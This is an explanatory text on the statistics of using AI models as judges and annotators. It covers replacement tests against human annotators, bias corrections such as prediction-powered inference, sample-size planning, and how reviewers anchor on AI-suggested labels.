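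Suppose that, on 100 items, the person matches the other annotators better on 22, the model does so on 18, and they tie on 60. Counting ties for both, the model's share is 78% and the person's is 82%. Subtracting the 20-point margin for experts lowers the person's share to 62%, and the model's share is then significantly higher (p is about 0.007). Subtracting the 10-point margin for crowd workers lowers it only to 72%, and the difference is not significant (p is about 0.17). Because the same labels can lead to opposite decisions, the researcher should fix the margin before seeing the results.

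Calderon and colleagues applied the rule to six models and ten datasets, and their results show why raw accuracy is a poor guide. In one task, crowd workers chose among 16 possible relationships between two words. GPT-4o matched the majority only 38% of the time but passed, because the workers agreed with each other only 33% of the time. On MT-Bench, where the human judges were experts, it matched the majority 68% of the time but failed, even though the rule allows a larger margin for experts. The smaller sample may have contributed, as each expert had labelled only about 82 items.

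Models also passed on some criteria and failed on others within the same dataset. When rating images of skin lesions, all the models tested passed on features involving colour but did poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders. An overall pass could hide such a weakness, so each criterion needs its own test.

A researcher who wants the model to pass can compare it with careless or unqualified people, as Calderon and colleagues acknowledge. They therefore ask researchers to report who the annotators were and how well they agreed, and to use a margin below 0.1 and more items when agreement is low.

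The test also takes human work. Three people labelling 100 items produce 300 labels for each criterion. That effort makes sense for a dataset of 50,000 items but not for one of 500.

### Replacing one person or all of them

The original test requires the same people to label every item, which is rare in crowdsourced data. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the model's label, and compares agreement before and after. By default, the model passes if disagreement rises by no more than 10%, with allowance for sampling error. For example, if people's agreement is 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect, their disagreement is 0.40 and may rise to 0.44, so agreement may fall to 0.56.

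The study tested 18 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra, as substitutes for human judges on 20 datasets. With one standard prompt, the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%). With the best prompt for each, they passed in 95 (47%). Every model passed on a set of restaurant reviews. None passed on a dataset about loneliness, even though people agreed almost perfectly on it (0.90). Replacing one of the three human labels with a model's cut agreement to 0.61 at best.

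On ChaosNLI, six of the eleven models tested raised agreement when they replaced one person in three. Both this result and the finding that 32 models are worth only two to four human labels can follow from models choosing the most common label. In the earlier example, 60% of people chose entailment, 30% neutral and 10% contradiction. Two people drawn at random would agree 46% of the time, while a model that always chose entailment would agree with a random person 60% of the time. Adding such a model to a group of people therefore raises agreement, but replacing the whole group with such models removes the neutral and contradiction readings.

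Calderon and colleagues prove that, for tasks with fixed categories, the best possible judge under their test always gives the majority label, which is the right target for an answer key. For a project that needs the full distribution of annotators' labels, Omar and colleagues offer a stricter version in which a model also fails if it raises agreement too much. If the annotators belong to known groups, a researcher can instead run the test separately for each group. In either case, a pass supports replacing one annotator with one model, and the 32-judge study shows why it does not support replacing every annotator with a panel of models.

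### Whether agreement shows that a judge is valid

A model and an expert can give the same ratings for different reasons. If longer answers are usually better, a model that rewards length will usually agree with experts, but it will overrate long, bad answers. Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025) write in *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* that agreement among several human and AI judges should raise confidence in a finding but does not prove that any one of the judges is valid. They add that some qualitative researchers reject such comparisons altogether because they do not think one analyst's reading can be the standard for judging another's.

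In one dataset from the empathy study, the people seeking support had rated how the replies made them feel. On six of nine dimensions, the crowd workers' ratings were closer to theirs (a median kappa of 0.33) than the experts' were (0.11). A model that copied the experts perfectly would then be a poor guide to whether people felt understood. Kumar and colleagues suggest that both the support-seekers and the crowd workers may have been too generous, which would make them agree without sharing a real standard. It is not possible to tell from the ratings alone whether this explains the agreement.

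One reply is that the objection applies equally to people. Researchers already accept human labels based on agreement between annotators, and a replacement test is meant to show only that the model labels as well as another annotator would. Omar and colleagues make the same distinction. They recommend the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2, because even a model that answers at random can pass when people barely agree.

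There is also some evidence that more accurate AI judges are more likely to pass. One of the datasets, CIFAR-10H, contains photographs with known correct labels, and people identified the photographs correctly 94% of the time. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the people passed, while none of the 36 less accurate ones did. However, recognising a photograph of a frog is very different from judging empathy, and no test based on human labels can detect a bias that the people and the model share.

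Checking for a shared bias requires evidence from outside the ratings. For software projects, Baltes and colleagues mention using the developers' record of whether a change fixed the problem. Another option is to alter an item so that the correct verdict is known in advance. Dev and colleagues did this by inserting violations of the scoring rules into 16 records of AI agents carrying out tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 missed five of the violations, and the other three judges missed two each. GPT-4o wrote the violations, but its safety training often interfered, and a person had to edit 14 of the 16 records before the judges could use them.

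## How many human ratings an evaluation needs

A project that uses an AI judge still has to decide how many human ratings to pay for. Researchers often collect a small set of expert ratings, confirm that the judge agrees with them, then report only the judge's average. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) proposes a two-stage design instead. An AI judge first rates every item. Experts then rate a random sample of the items, chosen by a known rule, and the final estimate combines both sets of ratings. If the AI ratings predict the experts' ratings well, 65 expert ratings combined with the AI ratings can be as informative as 200 expert ratings alone, but if they predict them badly, the design saves almost no expert ratings.

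### Why raw judge scores mislead

Suppose an AI judge marks generated answers as correct or incorrect. It has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning it passes 90% of the correct answers, and a specificity of 70%, meaning it rejects 70% of the incorrect ones. If 500 of 1,000 answers are correct, the judge passes 450 of those and 150 of the incorrect ones, giving an estimated rate of 60% when the true rate is 50%. Having the judge rate a million answers instead of a thousand would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be about 60%.

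The size of the error depends on the true rate. This judge's expected score is

0.9 × true rate + 0.3 × (1 − true rate) = 0.3 + 0.6 × true rate.

With this judge, a true rate of 20% gives a score of 42%, and a true rate of 90% gives 84%. The score matches the true rate only at 75%. Differences also shrink, so an improvement from 50% to 60% appears as 60% to 66%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) simulated this judge on 1,000 items in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. The 95% confidence intervals around its raw scores almost never contained the true rate unless that rate was close to 75%.

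A judge's errors can even reverse a ranking. For example, the answer key for a test of two-option questions might come from a judge that is right on 80% of them. If model A is right on 85% and model B on 95%, and both are right wherever the judge is, model A matches the key on 95% of the questions because it makes the same mistake as the judge on 15%. Model B does so on only 5%, so it matches the key on 85%. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that this reversal always happens when every model under test is right wherever the judge is. In a more realistic test, they used Llama 3 70B's answers as the key for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Llama was right 79% of the time, but the key badly scrambled the order of the ten best models.

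Even a judge that agrees closely with people can bias a comparison. A judge that agrees with the truth on 90% of items can still score one model 10 points too high and another 10 points too low. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated comparisons between systems of equal quality and counted how often a standard test on the judge's scores found a significant difference. On five-point ratings, these false findings were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90 on measures such as weighted kappa, a range that researchers call "almost perfect". They fell to the intended rate only when agreement was above 0.99. This is probably because a consistent judge's scores contain little random noise, so even a small bias towards one system can produce a significant difference.

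### Correcting by sensitivity and specificity

Calibration uses a sample of human labels to measure and correct such errors. The older method reverses the calculation above:

true rate = (judge's pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the example judge, this gives (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 50%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical screening, where imperfect tests distort estimates of how common a disease is.

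The analyst has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from human labels, and the division magnifies any error in those estimates. The denominator is 0.6 for the example judge. If both rates were only 60%, it would be 0.2, and an error of 2 points in the numerator would become an error of 10 points in the result.

Correcting the judge's score this way can give a less precise estimate than having the same people label a random sample and averaging their labels. The example judge agrees with people 80% of the time. With 200 human labels and unlimited AI ratings, its corrected score has a 95% margin of error of about 9 points either way, while averaging the 200 human labels alone gives a margin of about 7 points.

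Lee and colleagues work out when the correction does better than the human labels alone. If a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85%, even in the most favourable case, where half of the answers are correct. None of the seven judges they tested on votes from Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

### Prediction-powered inference

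A newer method, prediction-powered inference, makes better use of the same labels. It takes the judge's average over all the items and subtracts the judge's average error on the items that people labelled. Suppose the judge passes 60% of all items, and people label a random 100 of them. The judge passes 58 of the 100 and people pass 49, so the judge's pass rate is 9 points too high on this sample. The estimated pass rate for all items is 60 − 9 = 51%.

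The method is unbiased however bad the judge is. The judge's error on a random sample matches its error on the full set on average, so subtracting the sample error removes the judge's bias. A judge that passed everything would give a pass rate of 100% on the full set and overestimate the sample's pass rate by 51 points, which leaves 49%, the pass rate from the human ratings alone. A judge that answered at random would make the estimate less precise but would not bias it.

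Rearranging the sum shows where the extra precision comes from:

49% + (60% − 58%) = 51%

The judge's pass rate was 2 percentage points lower in the sample than overall. This suggests that the sample was slightly worse than the full set, so the estimate moves up from 49%. A tuned version, PPI++, multiplies this adjustment by a weight between 0 and 1, which is lower when the judge predicts human labels poorly. For the example judge, the best weight is 0.625, which gives an estimate of 50.25%.

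The table compares the methods for this judge when half of the answers are correct, with 200 human labels and unlimited AI ratings.

| Method | 95% margin of error | Equivalent number of human labels alone |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 6.9 points | 200 |
| Correction by sensitivity and specificity | 8.9 points | 120 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 6.0 points | 263 |
| Tuned version (PPI++) | 5.5 points | 320 |

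In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the correction by sensitivity and specificity for any imperfect judge that does better than chance, provided the human-labelled items are a random sample of the items being judged. For pass-or-fail labels, no other standard estimator is more precise in large samples than the tuned version of prediction-powered inference.

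The researchers also tested the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models and using GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2 as the judge. Each comparison had 414 to 494 votes, and they treated a random 10% as the human labels. The older correction gave 90% intervals 0.76 to 0.96 wide, which is nearly useless for a rate between 0 and 1. Prediction-powered inference gave intervals 0.35 to 0.44 wide, and the tuned version gave 0.27 to 0.30. A plain average of the 41 to 49 human labels would have had a narrower interval, about 0.24 to 0.26 wide. These judges were too weak to help, although the tuned method limited how much they widened the interval.

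The older correction is better when the labelled items are not a random sample of the items under evaluation. Suppose a team labelled its sample last year, when 75% of the answers were correct, and now evaluates a batch in which 50% are. The example judge's average error on last year's answers was zero, so prediction-powered inference subtracts nothing from the judge's score of 60% for the new batch. If only 25% of last year's answers had been correct, it would subtract 20 percentage points and give 40%. The older correction gives the correct figure of 50% in both cases, because it adjusts the judge's score using only how often the judge passes correct answers and rejects incorrect ones. Lee and colleagues confirmed this pattern in simulations.

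That advantage disappears if the new answers are harder to judge. A better model may make subtler mistakes, which would lower the judge's specificity and make both corrections inaccurate. A new random sample is safer whenever people are available to label one.

### The sample-size formula

Kim's estimator works on the same principle as the tuned version of prediction-powered inference. It predicts a human rating for every item from the AI rating. For items an expert has rated, it adds the difference between the expert's rating and the prediction, scaled up to represent the unrated items. If experts rate one item in ten, each difference counts ten times. Statisticians call such an estimator doubly robust because it remains valid if either the predictions or the selection probabilities are right. The researcher sets the selection probabilities, so the estimator is valid even if the predictions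 are wrong.

The number of ratings required depends on R², the squared correlation between the predictions and the human ratings. It is the share of the variation in human ratings that the AI ratings account for. Suppose that the judge rates N items and experts rate n of them. The estimate averages the predictable share of the variation over all N items, but it can average the rest only over the n items with expert ratings. If σ² is the variance of the human ratings, the variance of the estimate is

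σ² × R² / N + σ² × (1 − R²) / n.

With n* human ratings and no judge, the variance would be σ²/n*. Setting the two equal and cancelling σ² gives

1/n* = R²/N + (1 − R²)/n,

and solving for n gives

n = (1 − R²) / (1/n* − R²/N).

In Kim's example, a study needs the precision of 200 human ratings, R² is 0.7, and the AI judge rates 2,000 items. Then n = 0.3 / (0.005 − 0.00035) = 64.5, so 65 expert ratings are enough. As N grows, R²/N approaches zero and n approaches 200 × 0.3 = 60. More AI ratings cannot reduce n below 60, because they don't explain 30% of the variation in the expert ratings.

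The next table shows how many expert ratings would match 200 for other values of R².

| R² | 400 AI ratings | 2,000 AI ratings | Unlimited AI ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 190 | 182 | 180 |
| 0.3 | 165 | 145 | 140 |
| 0.5 | 134 | 106 | 100 |
| 0.7 | 93 | 65 | 60 |
| 0.9 | 37 | 22 | 20 |

R² is usually much lower than the agreement rate. The example judge agrees with people 80% of the time when half of the answers are correct, but its R² is only 0.375, so matching the precision of 200 human labels would still take at least 125 human labels. GPT-5.2's choices correlated at 0.18 with users' votes on the LMArena comparisons involving one strong model. That is an R² of about 0.03, which would save six labels out of 200. Arawjo's rule of thumb is that a judge is worth using when R² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use when it is below 0.2. At 0.4, each human label counts as about one and a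 half.

The formula is unreliable for very small samples. *No Free Lunch* (2025) points out that even with unlimited AI ratings, human labels are needed both to estimate the average and to show how far to trust the judge. In simulations for *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), similar formulas were accurate except with fewer than 20 labelled items. Arawjo's software does not report corrected results with fewer than 15.

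One remedy, used in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026), is to set a plausible range for each of the judge's error rates from the human labels and keep the estimates within it. This can introduce a small bias but makes the result more stable. It reduced the average squared error by up to about 9%, or up to about 30% when the researchers also grouped items by the judge's confidence. The gains were largest with few labels.

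### What the judge's ratings are worth in practice

*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) applied the method at Amazon to estimate what share of the top four results in shopping searches were relevant. With 30 human-labelled searches, the standard error was 4.45 points. Adding Claude 3 Sonnet's ratings of 60,000 searches, which cost $946, reduced it to 3.50. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, this was equivalent to having about 48 human-labelled searches. Claude 3 Haiku, a cheaper model, reduced the standard error to 3.86 for $79, equivalent to having about 40.

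Sonnet's ratings therefore cost about $50 for each human-labelled search they replaced, which could easily be more than a person would charge. Most of that money was wasted, because Divekar found that 3,000 AI-rated searches worked almost as well as 60,000, as the formula predicts once AI ratings far outnumber human ones. At the same price per search, 3,000 would have cost about $47, or less than $3 for each human-labelled search replaced.

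In a live search system, experts spent two hours producing 100 labels, and a model rated 8,400 searches. The combined estimates ranked three versions of the system, and an experiment on real customers confirmed the order. The top-ranked version raised daily sales by about 4%. The model's ratings alone had been too high for all three versions and could not distinguish between them. This evidence is encouraging but limited, since a random guess would order three versions correctly one time in six.

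### Dividing the ratings between groups

An AI judge may predict experts' ratings well on some kinds of item and badly on others, as the study of empathic communication found. Experts can then rate a larger share of the items the judge predicts badly, as long as the analysis weights the ratings to correct for the uneven sampling.

Kim's example has two groups of 500 items, with an R² of 0.8 in the first and 0.3 in the second. The target is again the precision of 200 human ratings. The design with the fewest human ratings has experts rate 33 items from the first group and 61 from the second, a total of 94. Another design that meets the target uses 150 from the first and 45 from the second, a total of 195. Most of those ratings are in the first group, where the AI ratings already supply most of the information.

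The contrast exaggerates the saving, because few researchers would choose the second design. Sampling both groups at the same rate would take about 102 ratings, only eight more than the best division. Across the cases that Kim compares, the best division saves at most 12.9% over equal rates, and only when R² differs widely, at 0.8 in one group and 0.1 in the other. With 0.6 and 0.3, the saving is barely 2%. If human ratings vary equally in both groups, the best sampling rate is proportional to the square root of 1 − R². In the example, that rate is about 1.9 times as high in the second group. Researchers who do not know the R² for each group lose little by sampling both at the same rate.

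Giving every item a known chance of selection matters more. In the triage of MALLS, reviewers saw the most suspicious formulas first. The error rate among those formulas would badly overstate the rate in the whole dataset, and nobody could correct it because formulas at the end of the queue had no chance of selection. A random check of the unreviewed formulas would also solve this problem.

### When the judge is no better than the model

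Dorner and colleagues show that R² in Kim's formula has a ceiling when the judge is no better than the model it evaluates. Suppose each answer is either right or wrong, and the judge's verdicts are correct at least half of the time but no more often than the model's answers are. Then R² is at most 0.5, so the AI ratings can at most halve the number of human labels required.

The researchers first prove that no unbiased method using the same data can be more precise than the tuned version of prediction-powered inference. With unlimited AI ratings, each human label therefore counts as at most 1/(1 − R²) labels. They then write R² in terms of the model's accuracy and the judge's sensitivity and specificity, and check every point where it could reach a maximum. The highest value they find is 0.5, which R² approaches when the judge catches every wrong answer and the model is almost perfect.

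To see where the limit comes from, suppose a model gets 990 of 1,000 answers right and the judge also grades 990 correctly. The judge then makes ten mistakes, and there are ten wrong answers to find. If it catches all ten, its mistakes must all be false alarms, so only half of its 20 flags are real. If it misses some, it raises fewer false alarms but also catches fewer errors. When errors are rare, R² is roughly the share of errors caught multiplied by the share of flags that are real. Here R² is about 0.5 at best, and each wrong answer the judge misses lowers it further.

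The limit loosens as the judge improves relative to the model. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, one human label can count as up to four labels, and if it makes a tenth as many, up to 20. For right-or-wrong answers, an R² of 0.7, as in Kim's example, is possible only if the judge makes at most 60% as many mistakes as the model.

The same reasoning applies to AI-generated data, with the generator in place of the model under test, so human labels are hardest to replace when the data is already mostly correct. In the MALLS audit, 42% of the formulas were wrong. A judge that assessed 90% of them correctly would make about a quarter as many mistakes as the generator, and each human label could count for up to about eight. If only 3% of the formulas were wrong, the same judge would make more mistakes than the generator, and each human label could count for at most two.

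Measured gains were usually below the limit. On MMLU, each human label counted as fewer than two labels, except when the strongest judges evaluated Llama 2 7B, a far weaker model. The gain was below two even when GPT-4 judged the weaker Llama 3 70B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, the gain stayed below two, though it sometimes came close. Dorner and colleagues also had Llama 3.1 405B give a probability for each answer instead of a single verdict. This helped in every case, and the gain slightly exceeded two for Llama 3 70B, which was about 5% less accurate than the judge. These models date from 2024, but the proof does not depend on the models used.

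The theorem assumes that judging an answer is about as hard as producing one, which is false for many tasks. A program can check a finished sudoku far more easily than it can solve one, and a judge who is given a reference answer has an easier task than the model that had to find it. The theorem also assumes that people label a simple random sample. Dividing the items into groups could help if the judge were stronger than the model in some of them, but this was rare on MMLU. When GPT-4 judged two stronger models, the gain stayed below two in all 57 subjects.

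### What a small spot check proves

Many projects use no correction and have people check a small random sample of the finished data. Suppose reviewers read 120 items and find no errors. If the true error rate were p, the chance of finding none would be (1 − p)¹²⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 2.5%, so the check rules out higher error rates with 95% confidence. When a sample contains no errors, this limit is approximately three divided by the number of items, which here is 3/120, or 2.5%.

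If reviewers check 120 items from a dataset of a million and find no errors, the dataset could still contain 25,000 errors. Showing that the error rate is below 1% would take 299 items without an error, and showing that it is below 0.1% would take 2,995. A single error among the 120 raises the upper limit on the error rate from 2.5% to 3.9%. These figures assume that reviewers notice every error. If they notice 80%, finding no errors in 120 items is compatible with an error rate of about 3.1%.

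The number of ratings needed hardly depends on the size of the dataset. A random sample of 120 items estimates the error rate of a million items about as precisely as that of 10,000, although the same error rate means a hundred times as many wrong items in the larger set.

In *HumanLLM*, Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) used Llama 3.3 70B to turn posts and reviews from Reddit, Twitter, Blogger and Amazon into profiles of users, descriptions of situations, and questions about how people would behave. A second model, Qwen2.5-72B, scored the results from 1 to 10 on qualities such as faithfulness to the source. Filtering on these scores removed about 30% of the users, 60% of the situations and 40% of the questions. The training set had 1,195,717 samples.

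Three graduate students who had not co-written the paper then checked 120 of the training samples. Two of them rated each sample from 1 to 5, where 5 meant no invented content and high plausibility. The average rating was 4.65, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.65. Lei and colleagues conclude that the data is highly reliable and faithful to the original behaviour.

The average cannot support such a strong conclusion. An average of 4.65 could mean that 65% of the ratings were 5 and the rest were 4, in which case the data would be good with minor flaws. It could also result from about 9% of the ratings being 1 and the rest 5, which would suggest more than 100,000 badly wrong samples in the training set. Counting the samples rated 1 or 2 would distinguish between these cases. The training data also covers six tasks. If the check included 20 samples from each, a task with no errors in its sample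 could still have an error rate of up to 14%.

Combining the students' ratings with Qwen's scores might not have helped much. The filter had kept only samples with high scores, so the remaining scores varied little and were probably poor predictors of the students' ratings. A two-stage design would work better before filtering, with students rating a random sample of everything Llama produced. Their ratings would also show how much good material the filter removed.

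### Pilots, new judges and single items

The sample-size formula needs a value for R² before the study begins, so it has to come from a pilot, and small pilots give very uncertain values. If 30 items with both kinds of rating show an R² of 0.7, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.47 to 0.85. With 2,000 AI ratings, matching the precision of 200 human ratings could take as few as 34 expert ratings or as many as 113. If a team planned for an R² of 0.7 and collected 65 expert ratings, but R² were really 0.5, the study would have the precision of only about 126 human ratings. Kim recommends planning with a deliberately low value or trying several. The estimate remains unbiased even if the planned R² is wrong, and the team would see the shortfall in the wider confidence interval and could collect more ratings.

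A correction also applies only to the judge and data for which people measured the errors. Suppose a team found that the example judge's pass rate was 10 points too high, and an update then raised the judge's specificity from 70% to 80%. If half of the answers are correct, the updated judge passes 55% of them all. Subtracting the old 10 points gives 45%, which is 5 points too low even though the judge has improved.

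Changing the model under evaluation can have the same effect. In Chen and colleagues' Chatbot Arena test, GPT-4o-mini's specificity was 74% when Claude's opponent was Gemini 2.5 Flash but 44% when it was Qwen3-235B. Each figure rests on fewer than 50 human labels, so part of the gap may be chance. Even so, labels collected for one model may not correct a judge's scores for another.

Kim's method treats a single human rating of each item as the truth. If experts' ratings differ for no consistent reason, even a perfect judge cannot predict the differences, so R² stays low. Clearer criteria could then save more expert time than a better judge would. If experts share a bias, the corrected estimate has the same bias.

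Even an accurate average does not show which items are wrong. An estimate that 97% of a dataset is sound may be enough for training data, but every item in an answer key still needs checking.

All of these corrections also require people to rate without seeing the judge's verdict. If the judge is 10 points too generous, but raters who see its verdicts accept half of its mistakes, they will measure an error of only 5 points, and the corrected estimate will still be 5 points too high. The confidence interval will not reflect this remaining error, because it is calculated as if the human ratings were correct.

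## An experiment with reviewers who saw the AI's labels first

To measure an AI judge's errors, people have to label items without seeing its answers. Many projects save effort by having a model label every item and a person then accept or change each label. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), compared the two arrangements. Reviewers who saw the model's labels accepted most of them, so the model looked much more accurate when scored against their labels than against those of people who had worked unaided.

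### Three ways of showing a suggestion

The researchers took 200 quotes from each of two sets of recorded community conversations. The New York conversations, held in 2022, were about the Covid-19 pandemic and people's decisions about vaccination. The Boston conversations, held in 2021, were about problems in people's neighbourhoods. Community partners helped draw up a list of labels for each set, 20 for New York and 41 for Boston. For example, one New York label applied when a speaker mentioned an employer as a factor in a health decision. A quote could have several labels or none.

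The 410 annotators were crowd workers, each of whom typically labelled 20 quotes under a single condition. Five people labelled each quote in each condition, which produced over 7,000 annotations. In the control condition, people saw only the quote and the possible labels. The others also saw a model's suggestions, in one of three forms:

- a line of text under the quote, beginning "Suggested tags";
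- the same line, with a statement that the tags came from AI;
- the suggested labels already highlighted on the answer form.

GPT-4 supplied the suggestions for all three forms on the New York quotes. The researchers repeated the first form with suggestions from Llama 3.1 70B, and again with GPT-4 on the Boston quotes. A label became the crowd's answer if at least three of the five people chose it.

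### How the labels changed

The table shows how many of GPT-4's labels for the New York quotes people also chose. The ranges cover the three forms of suggestion.

| Share of GPT-4's labels chosen by | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least three of five people | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least four | 24% | 56–65% |
| All five | 8% | 28–38% |

Highlighting the labels produced the 38%. Stating that the suggestions came from AI made no notable difference to how helpful people found them. Of the labels Llama suggested, 65% were chosen by at least three people. These figures exclude labels that people chose but the model had not suggested, so they do not measure agreement on the whole task.

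The suggestions also raised the model's measured accuracy, which the researchers reported as an F1 score. F1 combines precision, the share of the model's labels that are in the reference, with recall, the share of the reference labels that the model found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a model assigns ten labels, and people who don't see them assign eight, four of which match the model's. The model's precision is 0.4, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.44. If people who do see the model's labels assign the same eight plus four more of the model's, the reference grows to 12 labels and the model matches eight of them. Its F1 rises to 0.73, although its output hasn't changed.

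GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 when scored against labels from people working unaided, and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions as text. Llama's average rose from 0.44 to 0.79 on the same comparison. On the label about trust in community organisations, GPT-4's F1 rose from 0.28 to 0.82.

A change of this size can alter the findings of a study that uses the labels. Unaided annotators found only four quotes in which a speaker based a decision about vaccination on data, which made this motive the rarest of the three personal motives on the list. Annotators who saw GPT-4's suggestions found 19, which tied the motive for second. According to the paper's appendix, GPT-4 had given that label to 12 quotes. If both counts are right, annotators applied the label to at least seven quotes where GPT-4 had not suggested it. Seeing it suggested elsewhere may have made them more willing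 to use it.

Reviewing suggestions did not save time. People with GPT-4's suggestions spent 66 to 79 seconds on each New York quote, compared with 54 seconds for those without. Those with suggestions also had to rate their helpfulness, which may explain the difference. They reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the task, but did no better on test questions with widely agreed answers.

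### Agreement that comes from the suggestion

Researchers often report high agreement between annotators as evidence that labels are reliable, but this inference is sound only if the annotators judged independently. If they all saw the same suggestion, anchoring can make them agree even when the suggestion is wrong.

A simple calculation shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose each of five people, working alone, has a 50% chance of choosing a given label. At least three of them choose it half of the time, and all five do so 3% of the time. Now suppose a model suggests that label, and each person accepts the suggestion without further thought 60% of the time and otherwise decides as before. Each person's chance of choosing it rises to 80% (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5). At least three now choose it 94% of the time and all five do so 33% of the time, and these figures would be the same if the suggestion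 had been picked at random.

Kappa does not correct for this. If the model suggests applying the label to half of the items and leaving it off the other half, each person still applies it half of the time, so the agreement expected by chance stays at 50%. Actual agreement between two people rises from 50% to 68%, and kappa rises from 0 to 0.36. Annotators who secretly consult the same chatbot could inflate agreement in the same way.

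Labels that people make after seeing a model's suggestions are also useless for deciding whether the model can replace a human annotator, because the model will easily pass the alternative annotator test if those people have copied its labels.

### Whether the suggestions made the labels better

In the experiment, people's labels moved towards the model's, but some of that movement may have been an improvement. The unaided annotators were not experts, and their agreement in a trial round was low to moderate. A suggestion can help a tired reader notice a theme they had missed. It can also lead people to reconsider what a label means, much as grading outputs does in criteria drift.

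Schroeder and colleagues had no expert labels to show whether a model's suggestions improved people's labels or only anchored them. They scored each model only against unaided labels and labels made with its own suggestions. A useful further check would be to score Llama against the labels people made with GPT-4's suggestions. If Llama's score hardly rose from its score against unaided labels, anchoring on GPT-4 would be the likely explanation. If it did rise, the labels might be better, or the two models might share the same mistakes. The two models agreed with each other (an F1 of 0.62) more than either agreed with the unaided crowd.

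The models, a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 from 2024, are old. A current model would probably make better suggestions, so accepting them would do less harm. But agreement among reviewers who saw its suggestions would be no better as evidence, because their agreement would still depend on the suggestions they shared.

### Experts and factual questions

Anchoring may affect even trained reviewers answering questions that have a definite answer. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025), assessors from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology judged whether a cited passage fully, partly or not at all supported a sentence in an AI-generated answer. They matched GPT-4o's label 56% of the time on 22 topics where they worked from scratch, and 72% of the time on 14 other topics where they saw its label first. The change of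 topics could explain some of the rise.

In this case, the AI's labels may often have been better. Another person rechecked 537 of the disagreements from scratch and sided with GPT-4o in about half and with the original assessors in about a third. Some assessors had overlooked a supporting statement in the middle or at the end of a passage, and moving towards GPT-4o's label would have corrected such mistakes. However, one person's rechecking does not establish which labels were correct.

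In another experiment, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 crowd workers check emissions figures against tables from company reports. The figures supposedly came from an AI, but the researchers had written them and planted the errors. The workers caught 82% of misspelt or invented values and about 77% of values from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required them to apply the rules for what counts as a valid figure.

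Everyone in the study saw a suggested figure, so the study cannot show how many errors people missed because of anchoring. They may have missed many of them because the task was difficult. On one table that required specialist knowledge, only 21% of people recognised that the suggested figure was right.

Reviewers who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of reviewers had no clear effect. When reviewers had to type in the right value after rejecting a figure, they rejected fewer figures, including fewer correct ones. A form that makes rejecting a label more work than accepting it therefore pushes the final labels towards the model's.

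Expertise reduces the influence of wrong AI suggestions but does not remove it. In a study by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews, 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

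The effect can be too small to detect in ordinary practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which some physicians had a chatbot's help. A classifier could hardly distinguish their clinical notes from the other physicians' notes, so there was no sign that they were copying the chatbot's assessments. However, this similarity does not show how the physicians would have responded to a wrong suggestion.

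AI suggestions can also save experts time, although they did not save time for the crowd workers at MIT. In *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants* (2026), experts extracted details of events from news reports. They adopted 60% of the details an AI had extracted, and the work took 25% less time.

### Labelling first and other remedies

The most direct remedy for anchoring is to have people answer before they see the model's suggestion. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels what a text reveals about its speaker, did this and then used the model's answers as a second check. This check revealed some omissions, such as annotators not marking the speaker of "This doesn't look vegetarian!" (in Italian) as a vegetarian. The project did not compare this order with the reverse, so its results don't show how much anchoring was prevented.

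*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that compared seeing an AI's analysis before answering with seeing it afterwards. In the trial, 70 US physicians worked on difficult diagnostic cases with a version of GPT-4 designed for collaboration. Those who saw its analysis first scored 85% on average. Those who answered first scored 75% before seeing the analysis and 82% after revising their answers. The difference between 85% and 82% could be chance, but on the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the physicians who saw the analysis first did significantly better, by about nine points.

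Answering first therefore did not make the final answers more accurate, but it did give the researchers answers that the AI had not influenced. A project needs such answers to measure a model's errors or how much people agree, and would lose them if it saved only the revised ones.

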